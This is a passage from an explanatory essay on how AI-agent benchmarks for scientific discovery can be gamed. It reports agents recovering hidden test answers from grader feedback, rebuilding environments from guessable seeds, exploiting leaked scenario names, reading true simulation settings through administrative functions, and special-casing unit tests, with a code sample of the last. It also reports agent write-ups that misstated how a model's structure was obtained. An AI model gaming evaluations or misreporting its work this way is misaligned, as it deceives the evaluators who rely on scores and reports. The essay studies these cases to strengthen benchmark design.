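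Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ACES*, ran this control on ODEBench, a set of 63 systems of differential equations from physics, biology and mathematics. In each of 100 rounds, they showed the open model Qwen3-32B its best equation so far and that equation's error, and asked for new candidates. The model recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly with the original names, but only 2 with anonymous names. It also recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations with their original names.

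They conclude that the high scores on named problems largely reflect recall. The drop from 17 to 2 is strong evidence that the model depended on the names, but it could have done so without having memorised the benchmark. A biologist who knows that two columns are prey and predator has a better chance of finding the equations, even if she has never seen the data set. Anonymising the names removes this legitimate clue as well as the cue to recall a memorised answer. The Feynman test also had no anonymous version, so some of its 31 recoveries may have come from a genuine search through fairly simple formulas.

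The runs also show that a good fit is weak evidence that an equation has the right form. On the anonymous systems, the error levelled off at about 10⁻⁴ of the variance, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.9999. That would easily pass the usual threshold of 0.99 for a recovered formula, but the model had the exact equations right for only 2 of 63 systems.

Abhyankar and colleagues' own method gives the language model a smaller role. The model only proposes which operations to allow, such as sines, exponentials or products, and PySR searches for equations that use them. With anonymous names throughout, the method recovered the right form, ignoring constants, for about 70% of the component equations in ODEBench. On a subset of 30 systems, it recovered 26 with the language model and still recovered 23 when a simple algorithm chose the operations by trial and error instead.

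### When a wrong structure fits

Program C returned a wrong formula because the right one was not in its store. A program that could write any formula might have done no better, because the training rows don't determine a single formula. They contain only b = 1 and b = 3, and at both values b² equals 4b − 3. The formulas 6a − b² and 6a − 4b + 3 therefore both fit the three rows with R² = 1. One more row with b = 2 would distinguish them, since the first gives 6a − 4 and the second 6a − 5.

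Abhyankar and colleagues call this an identifiability gap, meaning that different equations fit the available data about equally well. One of their baselines had this problem on the anonymous version of ODEBench. It asked GPT-4o-mini for complete equations and refined them in rounds. Its median error was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the variance on the trajectory it had been fitted to, but 3.45 times the variance on a trajectory with a different starting point, which is worse than guessing the average. It did not find the right form for any of the component equations.

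Their remedy is to collect data where the candidates disagree. If two candidate equations predict trajectories a distance D apart, at least one must be wrong by D/2 or more, whatever the true trajectory is, so an experiment there is likely to rule out a candidate. Choosing new starting points at random instead reduced the number of systems recovered from 26 to 23 out of 30. Removing the language model caused the same drop.

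In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) invented a universe in which two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r² + 0.05/r³·⁵, and a hidden property of the bodies adds a further force. This law existed only in their code, so nobody could recite it from a textbook. One agent working alone proposed a correction term with exponent 3, while a team of five agents proposed 3.4, which is much closer to the true 3.5. Yet the exponent of 3 fitted the orbit data slightly better over their narrow range of distances, from 1 to 1.41. It removed 18.4% of the error left after subtracting the inverse-square force, while 3.4 removed 17.2%.

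Over such a range the exponents are almost interchangeable. The curves 1/r³ and 1/r³·⁵ differ by a factor of √r, which rises only from 1 to 1.19. With a suitable coefficient, the two stay within 9% of each other, and the whole correction is only about 5% of the attraction. Small influences can therefore change which exponent fits best. One likely influence is the hidden force, which the fitted formula left out. In a second version of the universe, the true exponent was 2.5 and the best-fitting one was about 2.1, a difference Shetty and Braga-Neto attribute to the hidden force.

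They also worked out which exponents each data set could distinguish, treating exponents as tied if they achieved at least 95% of the best possible error reduction. On the orbits their benchmark used for scoring, the tied exponents ran from 2.05 to 2.40, which excluded the true value. Adding data from bodies dropped toward each other at close range moved the interval to 3.15 to 5.50. The combined data could rule out an exponent of 3 but could not single out 3.5. Ranking the theories only by their fit to the orbits would have put the worse one first.

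Sometimes more data of the same kind cannot determine a parameter's value. When a patient swallows a drug, the fraction F that the body absorbs and the volume V through which the drug spreads affect its concentration in the blood only through the ratio F/V, so halving both leaves the concentration curve unchanged. Shetty and Braga-Neto confirmed that neither four times as many blood samples nor three days of sampling instead of one could separate the two. Injecting the drug into a vein separates them, because F is then 1 by definition. If an agent fits this model to data from pills alone and reports a plausible value for F, the value came from its starting guess or background knowledge, and the good fit is not evidence for it.

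A benchmark's answer key can contain the same mistake. In DiscoverPhysics, agents experiment on simulated worlds and explain the laws behind them. Shetty and Braga-Neto found that, in two of its public worlds, the top grade for explanation required a distinction that no permitted experiment could reveal. All 15 models with accurate trajectories in those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where experiments could reveal what the grade required. To pass in the two worlds, an agent would have had to guess or know the answer from somewhere else.

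An invented law does not guarantee a clean test either, because the task description can leak it. When the agents in Shetty and Braga-Neto's universe could observe several systems with different hidden properties, they inferred the property in all eight runs. With a single system, they did so in one run of eight. But the prompt for the runs with several systems stated that the systems differed in an unobserved property of each body and gave that property a symbol, so Shetty and Braga-Neto say the result is not evidence of unprompted discovery.

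### Measured systems and sealed tests

Real measurements remove one risk: no program generated them, so an agent has no exact rule to copy. *ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on three physical systems: a small wheeled robot, a motor-driven disc with dry friction, and a laboratory fermenter whose air pressure depends on a valve and an air supply. The agent had to produce formulas that predict how each system moves or changes. It attempted each system five times with a description and five times "blind", with anonymous columns and no units or explanation, for a total of 30 runs.

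The agent could not reach the test data through its files, tools or conversation, and it had to recommend a formula before anyone computed a test result. After each run, the surrounding software searched the agent's files and messages for numbers from the test set. It flagged 16 matches in seven runs, and the researchers traced all of them to the training or validation data.

| System | Mean test error, described | Mean test error, blind | Physical structure, described | Physical structure, blind |
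|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot (metres) | 0.0430 | 0.0401 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Friction disc (radians) | 0.0417 | 0.0408 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Fermenter (bar) | 0.0232 | 0.0225 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The descriptions did not reduce the error, so Derner and colleagues conclude that the low errors did not depend on recalling a known model from a description. The collapse on ODEBench does not necessarily contradict this, because Abhyankar and colleagues counted exact equations, whereas the table's error columns measure prediction. In the fermenter runs, the form of the model depended heavily on the description. The agent always wrote a balance of air flowing in and out when it had the description, and always delivered a cubic polynomial when it didn't, but the polynomial predicted the pressure just as well.

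In most of the blind runs with the robot and the disc, the agent did arrive at the physical form. It may have recognised the familiar equations in the numbers, in which case the form still came from memory. Even so, the data had to pick that form out, as they do when program C chooses among its stored laws. This is better evidence than a formula prompted by a column heading, though it does not show that the agent could have found an unfamiliar law. The agent's method fits this reading. It never ran either of the two installed packages for searching through formulas, and instead fitted structures that it wrote itself. (In several runs it did select terms by regression from its own list.)

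Each recommended formula came with a record of how the agent had obtained it. Claude Code first compared these records with logs of the agent's actions, and the researchers then checked its assessment. They examined 150 items and marked 132 as fully satisfactory and 18 as partly so. The most common fault, found in nine of the 30 records, was an inaccurate or unsupported claim about the origin of the model's structure. Some records credited a choice to an analysis that the agent had run only afterwards, and others described a comparison as broader than it had been. These were modest faults, one claim in each record, but readers need to know where a model's structure came from to tell discovery from confirmation. The records were more reliable about parameter values, which matched those computed by the agent's script in all 30 cases.

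A matching number can still mislead. In one fermenter model, the agent reported a fitted value of 0.5 per second for the rate at which pressure returns to normal. But the agent had set 0.5 as the upper limit for the fit, to keep the simulation numerically stable, and the optimiser had reached that limit. The "fitted" value was therefore largely the agent's own choice. The record listed this among its limitations, but an automatic check for completeness could not have caught it.

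Derner and colleagues sealed the test data partly in response to an earlier system, *ASIA* (Piga and Forgione, 2026), in which Claude Code searched for models of a pair of connected water tanks and a small drone. Piga and Forgione reported errors comparable with or better than published results, but they acknowledged two ways test information may have leaked. Their software logged the test score after each attempt to monitor progress. The agent had instructions not to use the score, but it could still have influenced the agent's reasoning. They also gave the agent material from the research literature, where published test results had already shown which kinds of model do well. They did not measure how much either one affected the results.

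Sealing the test set closes only the first route. The agents in ASPIRE searched the web in 27 of the 30 runs, so they could still consult the literature, at least when they knew what the system was. Piga and Forgione point out that even without such material, a language model may favour well-established models because of its training. They also note that anyone can read the final code, but reconstructing the sequence of decisions that led to it is much harder.

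*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Derner and colleagues also cite, treats commercial coding agents as opaque "model-discovery operators". The researchers ran Codex and Claude Code 144 times on records of people playing a cooperative word game. The agents had to predict each player's next action or build a simulator of whole games. Because the data came from human players, there was no generating program to hard-code. The researchers recorded eight outcomes for each run (the scores, cost, time, script length, and the number of models, features and decisions that the agent logged). None of these outcomes shows whether a model's structure came from the data.

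In one comparison that comes close to the question, they gave the agents only half of the training data in half of the runs. This clearly hurt the results under only one of the four combinations of task and scoring rule. Perhaps half the data was already enough, or perhaps the agents would have written much the same models with even less. Withholding all the data, as Shojaee and colleagues did, would better distinguish these explanations. He and colleagues also found that the agents judged their own work well when predicting actions but poorly when building simulators, so an agent's own account is a weak substitute for such a test.

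### Prior knowledge and the claim it supports

An agent can still legitimately use a law it already knows, as scientists constantly do. Shojaee and colleagues criticise the older programs for searching an enormous space of formulas without any scientific knowledge, and they regard such knowledge as the main attraction of language models. When the data are noisy or cover a narrow range, several formulas may fit equally well, and background knowledge is often the only reason to prefer one.

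For the fermenter, the formulas that the agent wrote with a description had between five and six fitted parameters on average, compared with 19 for the blind polynomials. The agent's formulas also satisfied all five physical requirements in the description, for example that opening the air supply further cannot make the pressure fall faster. For the friction disc, only the formulas written with a description allowed the disc to stick at rest. This barely affected the test error because the test data contained little of that behaviour. An engineer would have good reason to choose the formulas that drew on prior knowledge, even though their scores were no better.

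The dispute is about how to interpret the score. If an agent recalls Newton's law and fits G, a small error supports the claim that it estimated a constant, but not that it discovered the law. The error also doesn't measure how the agent would do on a law that nobody has written down. A benchmark of famous equations can therefore be a fair test of an assistant for engineers, who mostly need known laws, but a poor test of an automated scientist.

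Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues (2026), in *automodel*, gave commercial coding agents a written procedure for model discovery and report that the agents found new, scientifically relevant models in astrophysics, blood circulation, agriculture, traffic flow and tyre behaviour. An agent cannot recall a formula that nobody has published, although it may well have assembled the formula from familiar parts.

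Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, tested such a result in the laboratory. In their method, a language model proposes about five terms at a time and a linear regression gives each one a weight. The program then keeps the six terms whose removal would most increase the error on validation data. Even a plausible term can therefore be dropped, and the model can propose others in the next round. Applied to genomic data, the method suggested a new link between DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, and the pausing of RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. The researchers then treated cells, sequenced them, and found support for the link. Prior knowledge had shaped the hypothesis, but the experiment could have contradicted it, and the model could not have recalled the result because the experiment came later.

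## Synthetic data: when the generator gives away the answer

An agent can exploit synthetic data without knowing any science. Whoever writes a generator has to choose the column order, the units, the source of random numbers and the scenario names. If one of these choices correlates with the correct answer, a program can use it instead of doing the inference that the benchmark is meant to test. The code may look ordinary, because only someone who knows how the generator works can spot the problem.

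### Why the direction of a cause is hard to recover

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Causal discovery is recovering the graph from data. Most benchmarks use acyclic graphs, in which no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. They usually supply observational data, which are collected without intervening in the system. Such data often show that two variables are linked but not which one affects the other.

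Suppose A is a random number with variance 1, and B equals A plus independent noise with variance 1, so B has variance 2. Now draw B first, with variance 2, and set A to half of B plus independent noise with variance ½. If everything is normally distributed with mean zero, both recipes give the same joint distribution of A and B, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them. An experiment could, because setting A to 10 would raise the average of B to 10 under the first recipe and leave it at zero under the second.

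A third variable sometimes helps. In the chain A → B → C, A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. The same is true of C → B → A and A ← B → C, so the data cannot separate these three graphs. They form a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. In A → B ← C, however, A and C are unrelated until B is held fixed, so the data are enough to identify the directions. Extra assumptions, such as non-normal noise, can settle other cases.

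Three variables allow 25 acyclic graphs, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. If a program is given the order A, B, C, with causes always before effects, only three arrows are possible: A → B, A → C and B → C. Each is either present or absent, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 graphs, and no two of them are in the same class. The program then only has to find which links exist, not their directions, and ordinary regression can do that. With five variables, fixing the order cuts the number of possible graphs from 29,281 to 1,024.

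### Columns in causal order

Shao and colleagues report one such case from *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 140 tasks in 12 domains that asks AI systems to devise better machine-learning methods. The task was to recover a causal graph, including the direction of each arrow, from observational data. The generator wrote the variables in causal order, so the causes of each variable were always in earlier columns. An agent's code allowed only earlier columns as possible causes, and its score rose in a single step from 0.018 to 0.639.

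That code doesn't look wrong, because every causal-discovery method needs assumptions. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) point out in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that researchers may know the order, for example when they measure variables at known times in a long-running study. On such data, the agent's restriction would be good practice. But the benchmark was presented as a test of whether a method can infer directions from the data, and column order normally gives no information about causes.

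Fresh data from the same generator would not expose the shortcut, because the columns would still be in causal order. Shuffling the columns before the agent's program receives them fixes this. The table shows what happens to a program that regresses each column on the columns before it, when the true graph is A → B → C and there is plenty of data.

| Column order | Arrows returned | Correct | Wrong |
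|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A → B, B → C | 2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | A → C, A → B, C → B | 1 | 2 |
| B, A, C | B → A, B → C | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | B → C, B → A | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | C → A, A → B, C → B | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | C → B, B → A | 0 | 2 |

Across the six orders, the program gets half of the true arrows right on average, no better than flipping a coin for each direction. In two of the orders, it also returns a link between A and C that does not exist.

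Shao and colleagues compared the shortcut with conditions in which the generator shuffled the variables or otherwise did not reveal their order. They put the score inflation at 0.621, the entire rise from 0.018 to 0.639. This figure is large partly because the comparison score was so low. A good discovery algorithm might score much higher than 0.018 on shuffled data, which would reduce the measured inflation without making the shortcut any more valid.

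### Variance as a clue to the order

Methods designed by people had already benefited from a similar pattern. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that variance tends to increase from cause to effect in simulated data, because an effect's variance includes variance from its causes as well as its own noise. If each variable in the chain A → B → C adds noise with variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the columns by variance then recovers the causal order, even if the columns have been shuffled.

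"Beware of the Simulated DAG!" defines "varsortability" as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. At 0.5, variance gives no information about the causal order, and at 1, sorting the variables by variance recovers the order completely. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in the paper's simulations, which followed common practice, but was 0.57 on a real data set of protein signals.

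Reisach and colleagues then wrote a deliberately simple program, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched the prominent discovery methods NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they standardized the data, rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, sortnregress did no better than the same regression with the variables in random order. NOTEARS also did far worse than before.

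NOTEARS takes this shortcut as a side effect of how it scores graphs. It looks for the graph with the smallest total squared error, and a variable with no causes in the graph contributes its full variance to that total. In the two-variable example, A → B has an error of 1 + 1 = 2, while B → A has an error of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so this criterion picks the correct direction. If A is a length and is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, its variance becomes 10,000, and the errors become 10,001 for A → B and 5,002 for B → A. The criterion then picks the wrong direction, even though A still causes B.

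### Repairs that leave new patterns

Standardizing removes the pattern in the variances but not the one in the correlations. In the three-variable chain, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.82 between B and C, whatever the units. Reisach and colleagues found that one can guess the direction of such chains better than chance by looking for rising correlations, even on standardized data.

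Data from later generators can also reveal the causal order. In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) examined a generator that standardizes each variable before generating the next. This removes the variance pattern, but in dense graphs the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain tends to fall along the causal order. Another generator, the DAG Onion, produced data in which the variance itself fell from cause to effect, so a program could sort the variables from highest variance to lowest. Herman and colleagues propose a generator that draws the strengths of causes and noise from a wider range.

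Kugler and colleagues suspect that designers can move such patterns around but never eliminate them. In an example unrelated to variance, they point out that many benchmarks draw their graphs at random. These graphs tend to have very few Markov-equivalent alternatives, so the pattern of independences determines the direction of most arrows. They compared FLOP, which cannot choose between equivalent graphs and picks one at random, with DirectLiNGAM, which is designed to find the directions and whose assumptions the data satisfied. FLOP did better on random graphs with 50 variables, while DirectLiNGAM did better on 50-variable chains, which have 50 equivalent graphs each.

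They also ask why designers remove the variance pattern instead of treating it as a legitimate assumption, since Lohse and Wahl found signs of it in some real time series. Herman and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from that work, because one real data set had a strong pattern and another had the reverse. If real data vary this much, a method that relies on rising variance may suit some applications, but its benchmark score doesn't predict how well it will perform in others.

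The most practical response is to measure the pattern and publish the result. Ferdous and Gani (2026) did this in *Composable Causality* for their own time-series generator after reviewers raised questions. Its varsortability averaged 0.93 for links within a single time step. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of returned arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series, was the leading method in their tests.

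| Method | Raw data | Standardized data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sort by variance, then regress | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order, then regress | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The random order scores as high as 0.79 because many arrows run from an earlier time step to a later one, so their direction is already known. The shortcut could apply to only one to three of the four to eight arrows in each graph. Standardizing also cut DYNOTEARS's lead over its best competitor from 0.23 to 0.05. Ferdous and Gani's toolkit now records varsortability for every data set and includes both simple regressions as baselines, so users can see how far a score exceeds what sorting alone would achieve.

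### A random seed that the agent can recover

Random numbers can also give away an answer. In a bandit task, a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. It sees the reward only for the option it chose, so it must balance exploring the options against exploiting the one that looks best so far. Suppose one machine pays out 60% of the time and another 50%. After ten tries on each, the worse machine will have paid out more often in about one case in four, so a program that commits too early will often pick the wrong one. A bandit score is meant to measure how well a program handles this uncertainty.

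The randomness in a simulation comes from a routine that computes random-looking numbers from a starting value, the seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers. In a bandit task on MLS-Bench, also reported by Shao and colleagues, the seed was visible as a setting and easy to guess. An agent's code recovered the seed and rebuilt the environment, including the hidden values that determined the rewards. The code could then pick the best option in every round, and it scored a perfect 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a genuine strategy.

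The program didn't need to explore because the rewards were already available to it. The code opened no private files and looked like a very good bandit algorithm. But the perfect score was a warning, like the zero error on Lorenz-96, because a program that has to learn the rewards will almost always try some inferior options.

Rerunning the program with a new seed would expose one that had stored the old seed, but not one that works out the seed afresh each time. Shao and colleagues recommend drawing seeds from a cryptographic source, with too many possible values for an agent to search through. (They also cite a walking-robot task in the benchmark EdgeBench where an agent inferred a reused seed.)

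Shao and colleagues constructed the column-order and bandit cases to test whether their audit method could recognise such shortcuts, so these cases do not show how often agents use them. Their wider audit of 2,385 runs included 139 ordinary runs on a smaller version of MLS-Bench, none of which had a misleading score. In the parts of the audit with complete records, regularities in a generator accounted for only 7 of 352 misleading scores. But the researchers judged this kind of shortcut the hardest to detect, so the low count may partly reflect cases they missed.

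### A scenario name that identified the hidden world

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had an accidental leak that many agents used. In this benchmark, an agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven components, such as the engine, the wing and the antenna. It can send out up to 200 trial drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design. The evaluators then test that design on 1,000 drones, and the score is the percentage that survive.

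Each of the 14 scenarios has its own hidden causal model, and the available data are designed to mislead. In the "Antenna Trap" scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Surviving drones therefore tend to have damaged antennas, and an agent that sees only the survivors may conclude that the antenna needs more protection, but protecting it makes things worse. In the "Deployment Zone Trap" scenarios, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both the drones' altitude and their failures, so altitude appears to matter more than it does.

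The software through which agents played the game returned the scenario's internal name along with the list of permitted actions, and these names largely describe the scenarios. One name ended in "env_shift", and an agent correctly inferred from it that conditions would change between the trial flights and the final test, without having collected any data that showed this.

Chen and colleagues noticed the leak when some agents seemed suspiciously well informed in their reports. They then counted how often agents repeated the hidden name in their final reports. Across 13 affected models, the rate ranged from 20% of trials for Grok-4.20 to 62% for GLM-5.1, and stronger models generally had higher rates. These rates imperfectly measure how often agents used the hidden name, because an agent can exploit the name without repeating it or repeat it without understanding the hint.

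Survival was 9 to 28 percentage points higher on the trials with the leak than in the repaired version, depending on the model, and 18.5 points higher on average. GLM-5.1 had the largest difference, with 94% survival when it had the name and 66% without it.

The 94% is puzzling because even an agent that knew the hidden model perfectly should not beat the best possible designs. Chen and colleagues calculated that those designs survive 78–85% of the time, depending on the family of scenarios, and their simulations agreed to within about three points. The trials with the leak may have differed from the main ones in some other way, or the agents may have benefited from more than the name. The leak clearly mattered, but the average gain of 18.5 points may not measure the effect of the name alone.

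Chen and colleagues repaired the game by hiding the name and blocking the agents' access to administrative functions. One agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had used those functions to read the simulation's true settings. This did not always help, because the agent often spent so many steps probing the software that it never submitted a valid final design. All the benchmark's main results come from the repaired version, in which the best of 30 models reached 68.0% survival.

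In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) give the agent a folder with a story, a data table and the questions, while a separate grader holds the causal model and the correct answers. They also tested whether the wording gave anything away by changing the story and variable names but keeping the rest of the problem the same, and the results remained stable. The generator can produce a new test at any time, but any pattern in the generator itself would carry over to every test.

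## EdgeBench: hidden answers and test seeds inferred from the grader

Keeping the correct answers in a separate grader protects them only if the grader's replies don't reveal them. An agent that can submit its work hundreds of times, and learns the size of its error each time, may be able to calculate the answers from those errors. It can do this without opening a private file or knowing how the evaluator made the test.

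### Twelve hours of scored attempts

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent improves while it works on a task. ByteDance's benchmark has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematical proof and games. Human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on the tasks for which the researchers recorded their time. An agent gets at least 12 hours per task, and the researchers plot its best score so far against the time it has spent.

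The agent works in one container, a sealed-off computing environment, where it has the task materials and can run its own tests. It submits its work to a second container, which holds the hidden tests and returns feedback. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* announcement (2026) mentions feedback in the form of scores, error messages and hints for improvement. The designers wanted rich feedback because people at work learn from failed tests, experimental results and expert criticism. They argue that a benchmark without such feedback cannot measure learning.

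An agent can collect a lot of feedback over a long run. On a task about gravitational waves, an agent running GPT-5.5 submitted 224 times in 12 hours. If a grader reported a separate error for each of 50 test cases, 224 submissions would give the agent 11,200 measurements of the hidden answers. The test would then no longer be usefully held out, even though the agent could not read it.

The *EdgeBench* researchers checked run records for scores that agents had earned without the intended ability, both while building the tasks and in stress tests meant to find weaknesses. They revised or dropped the affected tasks, so these cases are not among the benchmark's published results. The cases also don't show how often agents take such shortcuts in ordinary runs.

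### Recovering the hidden targets

One task is to write a program that simulates fluid flowing past a cylinder and predicts the velocity, pressure and type of flow. During development, the grader returned the absolute error for each test case, which is how far the prediction was from the target, but not whether it was too high or too low.

Suppose the grader reports how far each guess is from a hidden target number. A guess of 0 is off by 3, so the target is 3 or −3. A guess of 10 is off by 7, so the target is 3 or 17, and only 3 fits both guesses. If the grader reports each error separately, two submissions are enough for any number of such targets, because the agent can guess 0 for all of them and then 10 for all of them. When one error combines many numbers, such as the velocities at different points, the agent needs more submissions to separate them.

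One agent treated the reported errors as equations of this kind and recovered the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a table of the answers, which scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission that used a physical model scored 0.165. The table doesn't model any fluid, so it couldn't predict a new flow. This is a very direct form of circular validation, because the answers came from the same grader that scored them.

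Shao and colleagues put the score inflation at 0.835. As in the column-order case, the figure is large partly because the comparison score was only 0.165. On the final version of the task, the average scores of five models ranged from 24.2 to 69.9 out of 100. The old and new scores may not be on the same scale, but the later results suggest that a physical model could score well above 0.165.

In their own audit, Shao and colleagues found no case of this kind among 352 runs with misleading scores, perhaps partly because few of the benchmarks made it possible. For example, none of the 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, revealed hidden information through repeated scoring. The researchers also rated this shortcut nearly as hard to detect as a pattern in a generator.

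### One terrain or one lucky game

In another task, the agent must train a controller for a simulated two-legged robot. Each attempt at walking is an episode, and its return is the total reward the robot collects. The terrain varies at random, so the same controller can do well in one episode and fall over in the next. The task should measure the controller's expected return, which is its average return over all the terrains the simulator could produce.

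A controller's return on one terrain can be very different from its expected return. A controller that earns 300 on one terrain in 25 and nothing on the others has an expected return of 12, while one that earns 100 on every terrain has an expected return of 100. If the grader tests both only on a terrain where the first controller earns 300, it ranks the worse controller higher.

The first version of the grader used a single episode, with the same random seed every time. On the harder of the task's two courses, one run reached a return of 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. Another run tuned a small hand-written controller directly against the grader's scoring formula. The agent in the bandit case had to recover the seed to rebuild the hidden rewards, but an agent can overfit to a reused seed without knowing its value, simply by keeping whichever controller scores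 best.

Randomness can also help an agent when the seed is not fixed. In a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, the agent writes a program that plays the game. One agent removed a fixed seed after working out that more variable scores would improve its chance of a very high one. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. Part of that gap is luck, though part may be real progress, since the average includes early versions of the program.

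Luck alone can greatly raise an agent's best score. Suppose an agent submits the same program 311 times and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points. The best score will typically be about 290 points above the average. If the grader instead plays 25 games per submission and reports the mean, the standard deviation falls to 20 points, and the best score will typically be only about 58 points above the average.

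Two other cases involve different weaknesses. In a program-synthesis task, a submission that avoided the intended work scored 0.980, while the best submission that followed the intended route scored 0.121. In a finance task, an agent tried to find the target data on the web, but the network block stopped it.

### The repairs and their cost

The *EdgeBench* researchers responded with several changes:

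- They combined or reduced feedback that could reveal hidden targets.
- They limited the number of submissions and imposed waiting times between them.
- They tested programs with random behaviour on hidden sets of seeds.
- They extended the integrity checks to every location where an agent could write files.
- They cut off network access for tasks whose answers might be public.

They acknowledge that these measures do not stop every such attack.

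Combining the errors makes the targets harder, but not impossible, to recover. Suppose the hidden numbers are 3 and 8, the agent knows that both lie between 0 and 10, and the grader reports only the total error. Guessing 0 for both gives a total of 11, so the targets add up to 11. Changing the first guess to 10 gives a total of 15. If the first target is t, its error changes from t to 10 − t, so the total rises by 10 − 2t. The total rose by 4, so t is 3 and the other target is 8.

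With 50 targets in a known range, this method takes 50 submissions. If the grader reported each target's error separately, a single submission would be enough, because guessing the bottom of the range for every target would give each target's distance from it. Combined feedback therefore works best with a strict limit on submissions. A short wait between submissions adds little. The gravitational-wave run's 120-second wait still allowed up to 360 submissions in 12 hours, nearly as many as the fluid-flow agent used.

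These restrictions also give an honest agent less feedback to learn from. In the gravitational-wave task, the agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detection, and the grader scored five components separately. After broad changes to the signal processing stopped helping, the component scores showed that the largest gap was in the motion of the two black holes that produced the wave. The agent concentrated on calibrating their masses and raised that component from 64.2 to 89.0, the largest jump of the run. The total score alone, which was 52.3 before this change, would not have shown the agent where the problem was.

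*EdgeBench* has no experiment that varies the amount of feedback, so it is unknown how much limiting feedback hurts honest agents. The effect probably differs between tasks. Using a hidden set of seeds does an honest agent almost no harm and even helps it, because an average over many episodes is a more reliable guide than a single episode. Hiding the error on each case does more harm, because an agent with a real simulation could use those errors to find which flows it gets wrong.

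An evaluator can avoid much of this trade-off by using two hidden test sets, one for feedback and one for the final score. Data-science competitions often do this, with a public leaderboard during the contest and a private one at the end. The agent can then learn freely from the first set, but a table of that set's answers is useless on the second. This approach requires more test data, and the evaluator must keep all scores from the second set hidden until the run ends. The researchers do not list it among the possible repairs, and in *EdgeBench* the score an agent sees after a submission also counts toward its result.

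### Learning from feedback or reading out the answer

*EdgeBench* is meant to reward learning from feedback, and the fluid-flow agent did plan its submissions and use the replies to improve. But it learned the answers to particular test cases, while the score was supposed to measure whether it could write a program to simulate a fluid.

Rerunning a program on new cases helps separate real improvements from copied answers. If an agent sees large errors and realises that its grid is too coarse near the cylinder, refining the grid will also improve predictions for flows outside the test, but copying the recovered targets into a table will not. Many submissions could fall in between, such as a real simulation with a correction factor for each test case. For these, the number of adjustable values is a useful clue, because an agent can tune a program with 50 settings to match 50 unrelated targets,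 but can't do so with only three settings, however often it tries.

In some tasks, extracting hidden values is the intended skill. One *EdgeBench* task asks the agent to estimate the integral of a function it cannot see, using a limited number of queries. In another, the agent trains a roof-damage detector and must choose which satellite images to have labelled. The score in these tasks measures how well the agent chooses its queries. Shao and colleagues similarly hold in their audit rules that tuning a program on visible feedback does not by itself make a score misleading, but that fitting it directly to the graded answers can.

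The gravitational-wave run is harder to classify because the task has only one event, so the grader cannot test the method on another. Calibrating the masses looks like learning, since the agent was adjusting a physical model. It later raised its score for the Hanford detector's signal from about 47 to 95 by shifting the waveform in time and fitting the remaining error. Yet its spectrogram for the same detector, which shows how the signal's frequencies change over time, scored only 42.7, and its waveform for the other detector scored 57.1. An agent that had recovered the Hanford signal through valid analysis would probably have done better on both, although the grader may be stricter on those components. Some of the 95 may therefore come from fitting the grader's feedback. The researchers note that calibration and parameter search do not replace a coherent analysis of the data.

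*EdgeBench* also tested whether agents gain from experience or just from having many tries. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks, both in one continuous 12-hour run and in six separate two-hour runs with nothing carried over. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1. This is good evidence that the improvement was more than luck. But an agent that was collecting equations about the hidden targets would also do better in one long run, because each restart would erase them. Scoring both sets of programs on new hidden cases would show how much of the 6.9-point gain remains.

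## Programming tests: expected answers written into the code

The fluid-flow agent in EdgeBench had to work out the hidden answers from the grader's replies. In everyday programming, an agent can often read the answers in the unit tests, which programmers usually keep next to the code. Each unit test runs a function on one input and compares the output with an expected value. An agent can pass these tests by special-casing, the simplest kind of hard-coded answer, in which it writes a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output.

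Suppose the task is to count the primes up to n, and the tests expect 4 for n = 10, 8 for n = 20 and 25 for n = 100. This function passes all three:

```
def count_primes(n):
    if n == 10: return 4
    if n == 20: return 8
    if n == 100: return 25
```

So does this one, which tries every possible divisor of every number up to n:

```
def count_primes(n):
    return sum(all(k % d for d in range(2, k))
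               for k in range(2, n + 1))
```

If the input changes from 10 to 11, the general function correctly returns 5, while the special-cased one returns nothing. Unlike program B in the toy benchmark, the special-cased function contains three results of the rule but not the rule itself, so it should fail almost any new test.

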